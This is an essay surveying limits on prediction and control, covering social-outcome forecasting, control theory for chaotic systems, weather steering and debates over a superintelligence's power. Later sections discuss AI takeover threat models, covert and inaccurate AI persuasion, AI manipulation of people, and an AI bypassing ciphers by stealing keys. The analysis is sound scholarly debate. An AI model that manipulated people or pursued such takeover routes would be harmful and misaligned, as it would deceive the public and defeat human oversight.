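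A model can be useful even if its R² for a yes-or-no outcome is low. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* notes that R² is hard to compare between common outcomes and rare ones, such as eviction, which happened to 6 percent of families. A model that correctly gave a tenth of families a 24 percent risk of eviction and everyone else a 4 percent risk would have an R² of only about 0.06. But it would have found a group with six times the risk of the others, which could be useful to a charity deciding whom to help.

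The poor predictions of grades are harder to explain away. The teams' predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, which suggests that a better analysis of the same data wouldn't have helped much. But the teams used the methods available in 2017 and may have shared the same weaknesses.

### Unpredictable, or just unmeasured?

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). Many of the families had children whose grades had been much better or worse than predicted. One girl's father had died unexpectedly after the last survey, and her mother had become depressed. A boy who attended school online had spent one term working in the basement, where he played video games. His average that term was 1.75, compared with a predicted 3.15, and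 it recovered after his mother made him work upstairs.

Other causes were already present by age nine, but the surveys hadn't recorded them. An elderly neighbour had got one girl ready for school every morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities. Another girl had said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four possible answers, but their relationship was much worse than that.

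Lundberg and colleagues divide a model's error into two parts. Learning error comes from failing to find the best prediction for each combination of variables, and better methods or more examples can reduce it. Learning error was a serious problem in the Challenge because the models had only 2,121 children to learn from, and the variables would have had 2^12,942 combinations even if each had been a yes-or-no question. Irreducible error is the variation among children who look identical in the data, which no method can remove.

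"Irreducible" is a slightly misleading word for this error, because collecting different data can shrink it. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) makes this objection and argues that nobody can call an outcome unpredictable without specifying the information available. Lundberg and colleagues already define the error relative to a particular set of data, so the disagreement is mainly about wording. The Challenge is good evidence that those surveys can't support accurate predictions six years ahead with a few thousand examples. It is much weaker evidence about a predictor that could also read a family's messages and medical records, or update its forecast every month. Even that predictor would probably fail to predict some deaths and chance meetings.

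Larger datasets seem to help predict some outcomes. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2024), Germans Savcisens and colleagues trained a model called life2vec on Danish registers of people's jobs, incomes and health. It was better than earlier methods at predicting who would die within four years. But death and school grades are very different outcomes, so this doesn't show that Danish data would have solved the Challenge.

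### Simulating someone from an interview

Language models make it possible to predict someone's responses from their own account of their life. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer questions as that person would.

On a standard survey of social attitudes, the simulations chose the same answer as the real person 69 percent of the time. People who took the survey again two weeks later matched their own earlier answers 81 percent of the time. The paper reports the ratio of these two figures, 85 percent. Simulations based only on facts such as age, sex and race scored 71 percent on the same scale, which means that much of the accuracy didn't require an interview.

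A good predictor could beat the 81 percent. Suppose someone answers a yes-or-no question at random, with a 90 percent chance of "yes" each time. Two of their answers will match 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a predictor that always predicts "yes" will be right 90 percent of the time. People's inconsistency limits how predictable their answers are, but that limit is higher than the rate at which their own answers match.

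Simulations may also do worse on new kinds of question. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Tianyi Peng and colleagues built simulations from people's answers to hundreds of questions and tested them in 19 new studies. The correlation between the simulated and real answers averaged only about 0.2. The results apply to particular models and prompts, and newer models may do better. Still, a simulation that imitates someone's opinions well won't necessarily predict what they do in an unfamiliar situation.

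### A tie between people and machines

Forecasting contests test predictions about whole societies, such as who will win an election or whether a government will fall. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, a co-author of the Fragile Families paper, and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. They argued that human forecasters are already close to the limit of accuracy because most of their remaining error comes from the unpredictability of the events.

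Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. In spring 2025 the professionals led by 20 points per question. In summer 2026 they led by 0.26, which Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) treats as a statistical tie. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave the actual outcome. A lead of 20 points means the professionals typically gave that outcome a probability about 22 percent higher, for example 61 percent instead of 50. A lead of 0.26 points means 50.1 percent instead of 50.

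*Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reports that AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. No AI had won the contest before. But anyone can enter, so it tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction less directly than a match against a professional team would.

So far their prediction has held, but a tie doesn't show their explanation is right. Two forecasters can tie because neither can improve, or because both are equally far from the best possible forecast. For any given information, each event has only one best probability. If the two teams have the same information and one says 40 percent while the other says 60, at least one can still improve. A good test would be to combine the two teams' forecasts. If the combination reliably beat both teams, neither team's forecasts were the best possible.

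The speed of the change is also a reason for caution. The bots closed nearly all of the professionals' 20-point lead in a year, so that lead wasn't a sign of some special human ability. The gap was already very small in spring 2026, so the bots may now be slowing down near a real limit. But two rounds are too few to tell, especially as the questions change each time. If the bots pull clearly ahead in the next few rounds, the professionals weren't at the limit.

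### Persuasion without a detailed model

Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar prediction about persuasion, and it has fared worse. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Even trained people are evidently well below the limit of how persuasive it is possible to be. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was specifically about persuading people to act against their own interests. Giving to charity costs money, but many donors are glad to have given, so the study doesn't quite refute the prediction.

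Persuasion experiments give little sign that a superintelligence would need a detailed model of a person to change their mind. If one were needed, chaos in the brain could make people harder to manipulate, as Heninger and Johnson suggest. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla studied 3,160 people. For some of them, a chatbot covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points.

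The covert chatbot had far more time with each person, but it could argue only when the topic arose, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of knowing someone well. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), tested this more directly by giving chatbots personal information about the people they were talking to, which made little difference to how persuasive they were. The most persuasive chatbots made the most factual claims in a conversation, but those claims tended to be less accurate.

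## Can a system be steered without being predicted?

The persuasive chatbots changed people's opinions without a detailed model of each person. More generally, someone who can push a system and watch how it responds may need to predict very little about it. A driver can keep a car in its lane for hours without forecasting gusts of wind, by watching the road and correcting the steering. This is an example of feedback, in which a controller repeatedly measures the system, compares it with a target and pushes it back towards the target. Each forecast needs to be accurate only until the next correction takes effect.

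### A pinball with a magnet under the table

In Heninger's idealised pinball game, an error in the ball's path grows about fivefold at each bounce, so a 0.1 mm error exceeds a disk's 2 cm radius after four bounces.

Now suppose a magnet under the table nudges the ball after each bounce, so that the ball always reaches the next disk within 0.1 mm of the planned point. The bounce increases that error to up to 0.5 mm, and the next nudge brings it back to within 0.1 mm. The ball can then follow the plan for a thousand or a million bounces, even though each nudge moves it less than a millimetre.

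### The price in bits

The controller does need a steady supply of information. Suppose it has located the ball's path to within a band 1 mm wide, and a bounce widens the band to 5 mm. To narrow it back to 1 mm, the controller has to determine which fifth of the band contains the path, and that takes log₂5, or about 2.3, bits.

The data-rate theorem is the general version of this calculation. In a linear system, errors in certain directions are multiplied by fixed factors at each step. The unstable directions are those with factors larger than 1. To hold the system steady, the controller must receive more bits per step than

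Σ log₂|λᵢ|

where the sum runs over the growth factors λᵢ of the unstable directions. Directions in which errors shrink cost nothing. According to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), various researchers have proved versions of the theorem under different assumptions. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) notes that the threshold depends only on the product of the unstable factors, so one direction that grows fivefold and another that doubles cost as much as a single direction that grows tenfold.

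With 2 bits per bounce, the pinball controller can divide the band into only four parts. The error then grows by a quarter at each bounce, and 0.1 mm becomes 2 cm after about 24 bounces. Sending 2, 2 and then 3 bits over every three bounces is just enough, because it divides the band into 128 parts while three bounces widen it 125-fold. A ball moving at one metre per second crosses the 5 cm gap 20 times a second, so the controller needs fewer than 50 bits a second.

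The error growth that ruins forecasts therefore also determines how much information a controller needs. Each bounce uses up 2.3 bits of a forecaster's knowledge of the starting state, so forecasting a thousand bounces requires about 2,300 bits from the first measurement, which no instrument could provide. The controller needs about as many bits in total, but it can collect them from a thousand crude measurements.

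The theorem is exact only for linear systems. The same sum gives the minimum near a point where a nonlinear system would stay still, but holding the system inside a larger region is a different problem. If the connection between the sensor and the controller is noisy, the bits also have to arrive reliably and in time.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, prove a related limit that isn't restricted to linear systems:

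ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I

Here ΔH_closed is the entropy that a controller can remove from a system by using measurements, ΔH_open is the most it could remove by acting blindly, and I is the mutual information between its measurements and the system's state. Suppose a coin lies under a cup, and the controller may turn it over or leave it alone. If it acts blindly, which side is up remains as uncertain as before. Looking gives the controller one bit of information, which is enough to make sure the coin ends up heads.

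Some blind actions remove entropy. A marble released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom, even if no one measures its position. But if every available action leaves the system chaotic, a blind controller can't hold it in place.

### Holding chaos with small pushes

In lectures in 1985, the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that chaotic motion can't be controlled, because a small push only replaces one chaotic motion with another. *The Control of Dynamical Systems*, by Dubé and Després, quotes his view that John von Neumann was wrong to think small pushes in the right places could make any unstable motion stable. In 1990, Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a method that uses small pushes to stabilize many chaotic systems.

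The fish pond shows how it works. The population r becomes 4r(1 − r) each week, so a population of exactly 0.75 stays at 0.75 forever. But a small error there doubles every week and changes sign. Suppose a manager can slightly change the growth number, 4, by adjusting the food supply. Near 0.75,

next error = −2 × (error) + 0.19 × (change in growth number)

To cancel the error, the manager changes the growth number by about 10.7 times the error. This rule takes its form from *Improved control of delayed measured systems*, with the pond's numbers filled in. If the population is 0.76, raising the growth number from 4 to 4.107 makes the next population 0.749 instead of 0.730. The following week, a change of about 0.01 is enough.

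Chaotic motion eventually brings the population close to 0.75, so the manager doesn't have to force it there. The population is within 0.01 of that target about 1.5 percent of the time, so the wait may be a few years. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) notes that using only small pushes makes convergence slow.

A chaotic attractor typically contains infinitely many unstable repeating orbits, and a controller can choose among them. The same manager could make the pond alternate between about 0.35 and 0.90 instead. By contrast, if a system already has a stable orbit, small pushes can change that orbit only slightly.

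The method also works in the laboratory. In 1991 Earle Hunt used a modified version to hold a chaotic circuit containing a diode in repeating patterns by slightly adjusting the voltage that drove it. The longest pattern repeated every 23 cycles of the voltage. Other researchers have controlled a vibrating metal ribbon, a laser, a loop of heated fluid and an oscillating chemical reaction.

*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* simulated this kind of controller on laws like the fish pond's and found that it needed little more information than the theoretical minimum.

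If a system is sensitive to small pushes, a controller can also use them to move it a long way. In the 1980s NASA used small rocket burns and several passes of the Moon to redirect the space probe ISEE-3, which flew through the tail of comet Giacobini–Zinner in 1985.

### Upright without any measurements

A pendulum balanced upside down normally falls over. But if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough, it stays upright, although nothing measures its position. The condition is

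a²ω² > 2gl

where a is how far the pivot moves each way from its middle position, ω is 2π times the number of vibrations per second, g is the acceleration due to gravity and l is the pendulum's length. A 20 cm pendulum whose pivot moves 1 cm each way needs about 32 vibrations a second.

A tilted pendulum leans slightly further when the pivot is at the top of its stroke. At that moment the pivot is accelerating downwards, which tends to turn the pendulum upright. At the bottom of the stroke, the pivot's acceleration pushes the pendulum away from upright, but more weakly because the pendulum is leaning less. Over a full vibration, the average push is towards upright, and fast vibration makes this push stronger than gravity.

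This is consistent with the data-rate theorem. The vibration changes the system so that small errors no longer grow, and holding it upright takes no information. Similarly, someone allowed to rebuild the pinball table could cut a groove for the ball to follow.

### When is a long forecast worth having?

Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction: The Long and the Short of It*, ask which forecasts are most useful to someone who can change their plans. In each period of their model, a planner chooses a number X and loses

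½(X − θ)² + ½α(change in X)²

where θ is the best choice for that period and α sets the cost of adjustment. Because this cost grows with the square of the change, one large adjustment costs more than several small ones, which makes early warnings valuable. Every period the planner also receives a new forecast of θ for each future period.

The planner's best choice is a weighted average of the previous choice and the expected values of θ. In the 2018 version of the paper, Millner and Heyen treat α = 3 as a fairly high adjustment cost. At that cost, if the planner discounts the future by 5 percent per period, their formula puts 58 percent of the weight on the previous choice, 19 percent on the expected value for the current period and 11 percent on the next. Each later period gets about 55 percent as much weight as the one before, so the expected value ten periods ahead gets less than 0.05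 percent.

In a hypothetical comparison, the planner had a fixed amount of precision to divide among its forecasts. It put most of it into forecasts one to four periods ahead, even when the distant future was much more uncertain than the near future. Forecasts more than ten periods ahead got very little, even when adjustment costs were very high. Short-range forecasts can replace long-range ones because every distant event eventually becomes a near one, and the planner can then correct earlier mistakes.

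The result depends on this substitution. When the calculation left it out, long-range forecasts were often worth more, because they reduced a larger uncertainty and gave the planner more time to adjust.

Long-range forecasts also matter more when there is only one chance to decide. AEA's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) gives the example of farmers, who must choose their crops at the start of the season and can't switch if the weather turns out bad. The model leaves out such decisions, since its planner can always change course at a cost. It also assumes that the planner's actions don't affect θ. Millner and Heyen therefore think the model suits a town adapting to climate change better than the world deciding how much to emit.

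### How control fails

A controller may not be able to push in every direction that matters. For example, if a hand balancing a broom can move only from side to side, the broom will eventually fall forwards, however well the controller measures it.

Delays make control harder because errors keep growing until the correction arrives. If the pinball's nudges came three bounces late, an error of 0.1 mm would have grown to 12.5 mm. In the fish pond, a manager who makes each correction proportional to last week's error can't hold the population at 0.75, because with a one-week delay that rule works only if errors grow by less than a factor of two each week. A manager who uses last week's count to calculate this week's population can still succeed. Control therefore still requires a forecast that covers at least the delay.

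The pushes may also be too weak. If a push can move the pinball by at most 1 mm by the time it reaches the next disk, the controller can't recover from an error larger than 0.25 mm, because the error grows fivefold on the way and is still larger than before after 1 mm is subtracted. A correction also can't help once the ball has dropped between the flippers.

An opponent can cause all these problems on purpose. A second player could overpower the first with a stronger magnet, or cover the camera so that the first player couldn't see the ball. A controller's success with a ball that doesn't react is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do against an opponent.

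### Can anyone steer the weather?

Weather is hard to steer because it is chaotic and involves enormous amounts of energy. People have tried to change it since the 1940s, mainly by seeding clouds, usually with silver iodide particles that help them form snow or rain. National Geographic's *Can This Army of Drones Solve the West’s Water Crisis?* (2026) reports that a 2017 experiment called SNOWIE was the first to confirm that seeding produces snow. One 24-minute run produced about 340,000 cubic metres of water. Katja Friedrich, one of the scientists, said the amounts were smaller than they had hoped. The utility Idaho Power estimates that its seeding increases precipitation by about 10 percent on average.

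The start-up Rainmaker now seeds clouds with drones. Its *Validation Report* (2026) estimates that seven missions in Alaska in August produced about 71,000 cubic metres of water in three hours. Friedrich sees promise in the drones but is sceptical of the company's figures. Even if the figures are right, seeding gets a little more water out of suitable clouds, which is much easier than steering a storm.

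Attempts to weaken hurricanes have been less successful. In 1961 an aircraft seeded Hurricane Esther with silver iodide, and the winds near the storm's centre seemed to lose energy. Project STORMFURY tested seeding from 1962 to 1981 but never confirmed a reliable effect. Hurricanes weaken and strengthen naturally, so one that weakens after seeding is only weak evidence that seeding works. *Convex Optimization of Initial Perturbations toward Quantitative Weather Control* (2024) states that no study has succeeded in controlling severe weather in the real world.

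Simulations have been more encouraging. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025) tested a feedback controller on a simulated cyclone. The controller had only imperfect hourly observations of the cyclone. It used them to run 100 forecasts one hour ahead and choose where to remove water vapour from the air just above the sea. Over 72 hours, this weakened the cyclone in five of six tests, failing only in the one that allowed the fewest changes. Removing vapour was most effective about 250 km from the cyclone's centre.

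The area treated at any one time could be smaller than 1,000 km², compared with around 100,000 km² in an earlier study of cooling the sea. But the controller had to remove about half a gram of vapour from each kilogram of air in the lowest 500 metres, which is nearly 300,000 tonnes of water over 1,000 km². Sawada and colleagues say this is roughly equivalent to cutting evaporation by 25 to 50 percent, and the treated area would have to keep moving with the storm. The test was also easier than controlling a real cyclone in one respect, because the controller's forecasts used the same model that produced the simulated cyclone and so had the physical laws exactly right.

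Another proposal, "weather jiu-jitsu", would use smaller pushes several days earlier and let the atmosphere amplify them. *Wild New Study Claims We Can Nudge Hurricanes Away From Land* (Lapointe, 2026) describes simulations that Qin Huang and colleagues ran with the AI weather model Aurora and conventional atmospheric models. Simulated pushes a week before Hurricane Sandy reached land in 2012 moved its path by about 320 km and kept it mostly offshore. Other simulated pushes raised the lowest temperatures of the 2021 Texas freeze by about 10 °C and reduced the water in a 2022 storm system over California by 5 percent.

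The atmospheric scientist Kerry Emanuel told Lapointe that energy trades off against predictability. A weaker push needs more time to grow, so its result is less certain. For example, if small differences double every day, a push seven days ahead can be 128 times weaker than one on the day itself. But errors in the measured state of the atmosphere also grow 128-fold in that time. If those errors are larger than the push, they will affect the storm's path more than the push does. Emanuel also noted that the altered path took Sandy dangerously close to Cape Cod and Nantucket.

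Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that small errors grow too slowly in several AI weather models, so a small push tested in one of these models might have a very different effect in the real atmosphere. Parolari (2026) reports in *Un grupo de científicos quiere aprovechar el “efecto mariposa” para desviar huracanes* that the simulated pushes are also beyond present technology.

Huang agrees that a working system would need feedback, with forecasters recalculating the storm's path after each push and correcting it again. The team hopes eventually to test this on a storm far out at sea. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) describes a longer-term Japanese programme that is exploring ways to make heavy rainfall less intense by 2050.

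## What do these limits imply for a superintelligence?

Several writers have argued from chaos, computational complexity or scarce data to conclusions about how powerful AI could become. Most of the disagreement is about whether those conclusions follow from the mathematical limits. A limit on prediction doesn't automatically limit power, because a controller can hold a chaotic system on course without forecasting it far ahead.

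### Low ceilings

Heninger and Johnson question the assumption that a superintelligence would far outperform people at almost everything. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Doing many tasks well requires predicting what will happen.
2. Some of those predictions concern chaotic systems, so no intelligence can make them reliably.
3. Therefore even a superintelligence would not do those tasks very well.

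Headroom is the gap between human performance at a task and the best performance that physics allows. AI Impacts illustrates it with three games. Tic-tac-toe has almost no headroom, because most children learn to force a draw. Chess has plenty, and computers have beaten the best human players since 1997. Planning a pinball shot through many bounces has little, because the motion is chaotic.

The argument holds for planning a pinball shot. But players want a high score, and AI Impacts notes that a machine could score higher than people by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table. It can be possible to do a task better even when one method of doing it can't be improved.

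The argument may also rule out things people have already done. People face the same chaos, and if it prevented good planning, nobody could have landed on the Moon. Defenders of the argument can reply that people succeeded by finding the predictable parts of the world, and that few of those parts are left to find. But chaos theory doesn't support the claim that few are left. Someone who made that claim in 1900 would have been wrong, because antibiotics, computers and weather satellites all came later.

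Yudkowsky makes the related point that a bounded quantity can still be enormous. For example, Lloyd's limit on the speed of a one-kilogram computer is more than 10³⁴ times the speed of an AI chip today.

An AI competing with people also needs only to do better than they do. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, gives an example from chess. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was about 2,882, and in 2016 the program Komodo had a rating of 3,358. The rating formula gives Komodo about 94 percent of the points in a single game. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match 99.8 percent of the time. (Draws make the real figure a little different.)

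Small advantages in forecasting can add up in the same way if an AI can use them often. Someone who wins even-money bets 52 percent of the time will be ahead after 1,000 bets about nine times in ten, and almost certainly after 10,000. But in a single large gamble, such as starting a war, a 52 percent chance is little better than a coin toss.

### Plans that depend on everything going right

AI Impacts calls it ridiculous to argue that an AI could plan a catastrophe through a chain of events that no human could understand, because some step in the chain will depend on something chaotic. In the kind of story people sometimes tell, an AI confined to a box says something that makes its listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet, and the events that follow end with the AI's factories ready to kill everyone.

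A long plan is likely to fail if every step must go as predicted. If a plan has 20 steps and each has a 90 percent chance of going as predicted, the whole plan works only 12 percent of the time. If the planner can check each step and retry a failed one once, with the same chance of success, each step succeeds 99 percent of the time and the plan works 82 percent of the time. This requires the planner to follow events as they happen, and a failure must not ruin the next attempt. Someone who fails to overthrow a government, for example, may not get a second try.

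A good planner would also choose plans with few fragile steps. Someone who wants to influence an election in ten years can start collecting money and allies now, which will be useful whoever runs, without predicting who the candidates will be. So if elaborate plans fail, we can infer little about a superintelligence that knows this and avoids them.

Opponents can make themselves unpredictable, however. A person who chooses rock, paper or scissors by rolling a die will do as well on average against a superintelligence as against a child. This limits what a superintelligence can achieve, but only in contests where random play is good enough, which rules out games like chess.

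### An AI chief executive

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, develop the argument from chaos into one about who would win a struggle between people and AI:

1. The further ahead a decision's effects lie, the less a better information processor can improve on simple rules of thumb.
2. Leading a company or a country, or taking over the world, depends on decisions with distant effects.
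3. People will have AI to help with work that someone can judge as soon as it is finished, such as engineering and computer security.
4. Therefore an AI with long-term goals would probably not have a large advantage over people with AI assistants.

Barak and Edelman imagine two rival companies. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run entirely by AI. An AI adviser can explain a suggestion, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share, in terms that people can check. An AI chief executive might follow a strategy that nobody could evaluate until it had succeeded or failed. They doubt that such strategies would be much better, because too much of the future is unpredictable.

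They support this with scores from tests that the Swedish army gave to young men. Doctors averaged 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, higher than about 88 percent of men. The heads of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 0.85 (about 80 percent), and mayors averaged 0.6 (about 73 percent). If processing information were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 percent.

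However, the heads of companies with 10 to 24 employees averaged only 0.4 in the same data, so scores rise with company size. AI Impacts suggests that intelligence may trade off against other qualities a leader needs, such as charisma. Companies might then accept less intelligent leaders even though more intelligence would help, and an AI might not face the same trade-off. The scores also describe differences among people, which may be small compared with the gap between people and a superintelligence.

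The human chief executive also has to add something the AI advisers lack. Barak and Edelman note that teams of a person and a chess program regularly beat programs alone in the 1990s and 2000s. According to Gwern, by 2018 the person added nothing. Companies are much less predictable than chess, so human judgement might stay useful for longer. But people are slow, and an AI that could revise a company's plans every hour would not need to forecast nearly as far ahead as a board that meets every month.

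AI Impacts agrees that unpredictability shrinks the advantage of intelligence, but doesn't think the advantage shrinks to nearly zero. People are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable. Barak and Edelman also have to assume that the AI assistants stay on the human side, which would need its own argument.

Barak and Edelman present their claims as more likely than not, rather than proven, so they don't have to show that every long-term strategy an AI might use would fail. One reader objected that they do, because an AI needs only one that works. That objection does apply to anyone who treats their argument as a guarantee of safety.

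### Copying and manipulating people

Heninger and Johnson also conclude from chaos in the brain that a superintelligence might find people hard to manipulate. In the method AI Impacts describes, the AI simulates a person, tries many messages on the simulation and sends the one that works best. This method fails if chaos makes the simulation unreliable.

But that rules out only one method, and the persuasion experiments suggest that AI can change people's minds without it. AI Impacts proposes checking how well the most effective human brainwashing works. This would be useful, but it would show only what people can achieve, and an AI might achieve more. Barak and Edelman are also sceptical, and point out that greater intelligence doesn't help much in talking a dog into giving up its bone, although a person could still get the bone by offering the dog meat.

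The second conclusion is that chaos makes it harder to emulate a brain, or simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. AI Impacts collected estimates of the computation this would take, which range from 10¹¹ to 10⁴³ calculations a second, depending mainly on how much detail the simulation needs. If each neuron behaves chaotically in ways that matter, the simulation may have to include its proteins. If the proteins amplify still smaller disturbances, it may have to include their atoms. Some people use the difficulty of brain emulation as an upper limit on the difficulty of building AI with general, human-level abilities, so Heninger and Johnson conclude that such AI might be harder to build than otherwise expected.

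An emulation doesn't have to match the original brain moment by moment, though. A single extra spike would also change the course of the real brain's activity, but the person could still read and do arithmetic. Similarly, a simulated atmosphere produces realistic storms long after it has stopped matching the real weather. Chaos prevents an emulation from predicting what a particular person will do next Tuesday, but it doesn't necessarily prevent the emulation from doing that person's job.

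Heninger and Johnson describe a harder case, in which the brain's long-run statistics also change unpredictably. There might then be no simplified model that is good enough. AI Impacts adds that chaos may be essential to some abilities, because evolution would otherwise have removed more of it. But an ability that works reliably can't depend on which of many unpredictable paths the brain takes. If chaos helps by adding variety, random numbers could probably do the same.

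Brain emulation has progressed slowly. AI Impacts noted in 2023 that nobody had made a simulated worm that behaves like *C. elegans*, although biologists have known the connections among its 302 neurons since 1986. But companies built today's leading AI systems without copying brains, so the slow progress is now weak evidence about what AI can do.

### Is human-like thinking too hard to learn?

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes a different argument, based on computational complexity. It claims to prove that building AI with human-like thinking is intractable, meaning that the work required grows too fast to be feasible as situations become more complicated.

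They imagine an engineer with perfect data, meaning an unlimited supply of situations, each paired with something a person might do in it. The engineer has to use these examples to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves as people do. The program only has to behave in a human way slightly more often than a random guesser would, and the engineer is allowed to fail most of the time.

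The proof uses a problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed to be hard in 2022. Given a source of yes-or-no questions, the problem is to decide whether a short, fast program answers all of them correctly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, when one of the two is known to be true. A fast learning method would solve this problem. One could train a program on some of the questions and test it on new ones. If the program beat guessing, the first possibility would be true, and if repeated attempts failed, the second would almost certainly be true. But if NP-hard problems are intractable, then so is this one, and no such learning method exists.

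Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that only looks human-like. In outline, they argue that:

1. No fast method can learn every pattern of behaviour that a short, fast program could produce.
2. Human behaviour is one such pattern.
3. Therefore no fast method can learn human behaviour.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a method that can't learn from every source of examples may still be able to learn from human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies this as the main flaw. The informal problem is about human behaviour, but the proof needs a method that can learn from any source whose examples a computer could generate quickly.

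Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would show that no program can learn to classify the images in the ImageNet photo collection, although neural networks have done so. It would even show that no program can learn to tell bright images from dark ones. A learner succeeds at such tasks because it has an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others, that suits the data. For example, the design of convolutional networks suits natural images.

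Some patterns are too hard to learn, such as those produced by the pseudorandom functions used in cryptography. To repair the proof, someone would have to show that human behaviour contains such patterns and that they matter. Guerzhoy considers people who encrypt messages with a secret list of random numbers. No AI could learn to predict the encrypted text without the list, but neither could another person, so this would hardly show that the AI isn't human-like.

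Van Rooij and colleagues argue that although current AI can seem human-like, rigorous tests expose the differences, and the errors will remain however much the systems improve. Their theorem can't establish that the errors will remain, because it concerns how the work grows as situations get more complicated and gives no figure for situations of any particular size. AI can also already predict people's answers to survey questions much better than by guessing, so it meets the theorem's low standard for that part of human behaviour.

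Guerzhoy hasn't proved the opposite, that human-like thinking is feasible to learn. But even if someone proved that it isn't, we could conclude little about how powerful an AI could be, since chess programs beat people without playing like them.

### When worst-case hardness matters

Other writers apply complexity theory to what an AI could do once it exists. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Adams (2026) calls it a sturdier foundation for judging AI's limits than intuitions about intelligence. Gwern sets out a version of the argument in order to criticise it. Shortened, it is:

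1. Most problems an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or worse.
2. On such problems, even the best reasoner can handle only slightly larger cases than its rivals.
3. Handling slightly larger cases brings only slightly greater rewards.
4. Therefore AI will have only small effects on the world.

Gwern takes the argument mainly from the writer Ramez Naam, who applied it to AI that designs better AI. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. That mind would be about 70 percent as intelligent as the AI that designed it, so there would be no runaway improvement. Gwern objects that the AI could do better by copying itself. Naam's calculation also assumes a fixed amount of computing power, and an AI might obtain more.

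The claim that most problems are NP-hard is about their hardest cases, which may not be the ones people meet. Naam used protein folding as an example, but AlphaFold has since shown that natural proteins can be much easier than the worst case. Approximate answers are also often enough. For example, Gwern mentions a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that researchers have shown is at most 0.05 percent longer than the shortest possible tour.

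A superintelligence could also sometimes change a problem to make it easier. A warehouse robot that navigates less well than a person can follow markings on the floor. Someone designing a new protein doesn't have to predict how every sequence folds, because they can choose one that folds reliably.

The claim about rewards is also doubtful. A shipping company with a profit margin of a few percent would gain a lot from routes that were 1 or 2 percent cheaper. Gwern compares animals by their number of neurons, and a human has about 113 times as many as a cat. Each extra neuron may have added less than the one before, but humans still took over the planet.

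Gwern's critics accept many of these points but think complexity theory is more useful than the essay suggests. A comment in *Complexity no bar to AI*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, calls the theory a decent guide to difficulty, especially when it measures how hard it is to find approximate answers in average cases. The commenter lazygraduatestudent, who studies complexity theory, adds that many problems, including some that involve chaotic systems, are hard in practice and also have theoretical reasons to be hard. The same commenter says this doesn't make AI safe.

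Worst-case results matter most when someone deliberately chooses hard cases, as cipher designers do. Problems in nature usually aren't chosen this way. Worst-case results also matter when a task requires a guarantee for every possible input. For example, no method can check every program for security flaws. But engineers can write their software so that its security can be proved, and Barak and Edelman hope AI will make this much more common. Defenders can therefore use ciphers that are hard for attackers to break and software that is easy to check.

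Attackers can also avoid the hard problem. Gwern lists methods that the US National Security Agency has used, such as intercepting computers in the post, tapping cables and stealing keys. An AI facing an unbreakable cipher could try similar methods, and complexity theory doesn't limit how well they would work.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks intelligence will be extremely valuable but will run into other limits. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he compares this to an air force with plenty of pilots but too few planes, where training more pilots doesn't help. The limits he lists include the laws of physics, human laws, people's habits and chaos. Because of chaos, even a very powerful AI could predict the general three-body problem only slightly further ahead than people can today.

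The limits that matter most for science are missing data and the time it takes to collect them. Amodei says that particle physicists already have many ingenious theories but lack the data to choose between them. Some people might argue from this that:

1. No amount of thinking can recover a fact that the available data don't determine.
2. Collecting new data often takes time that thinking can't shorten, because cells and animals grow at their own speed.
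3. Therefore a superintelligence couldn't do science much faster than people do.

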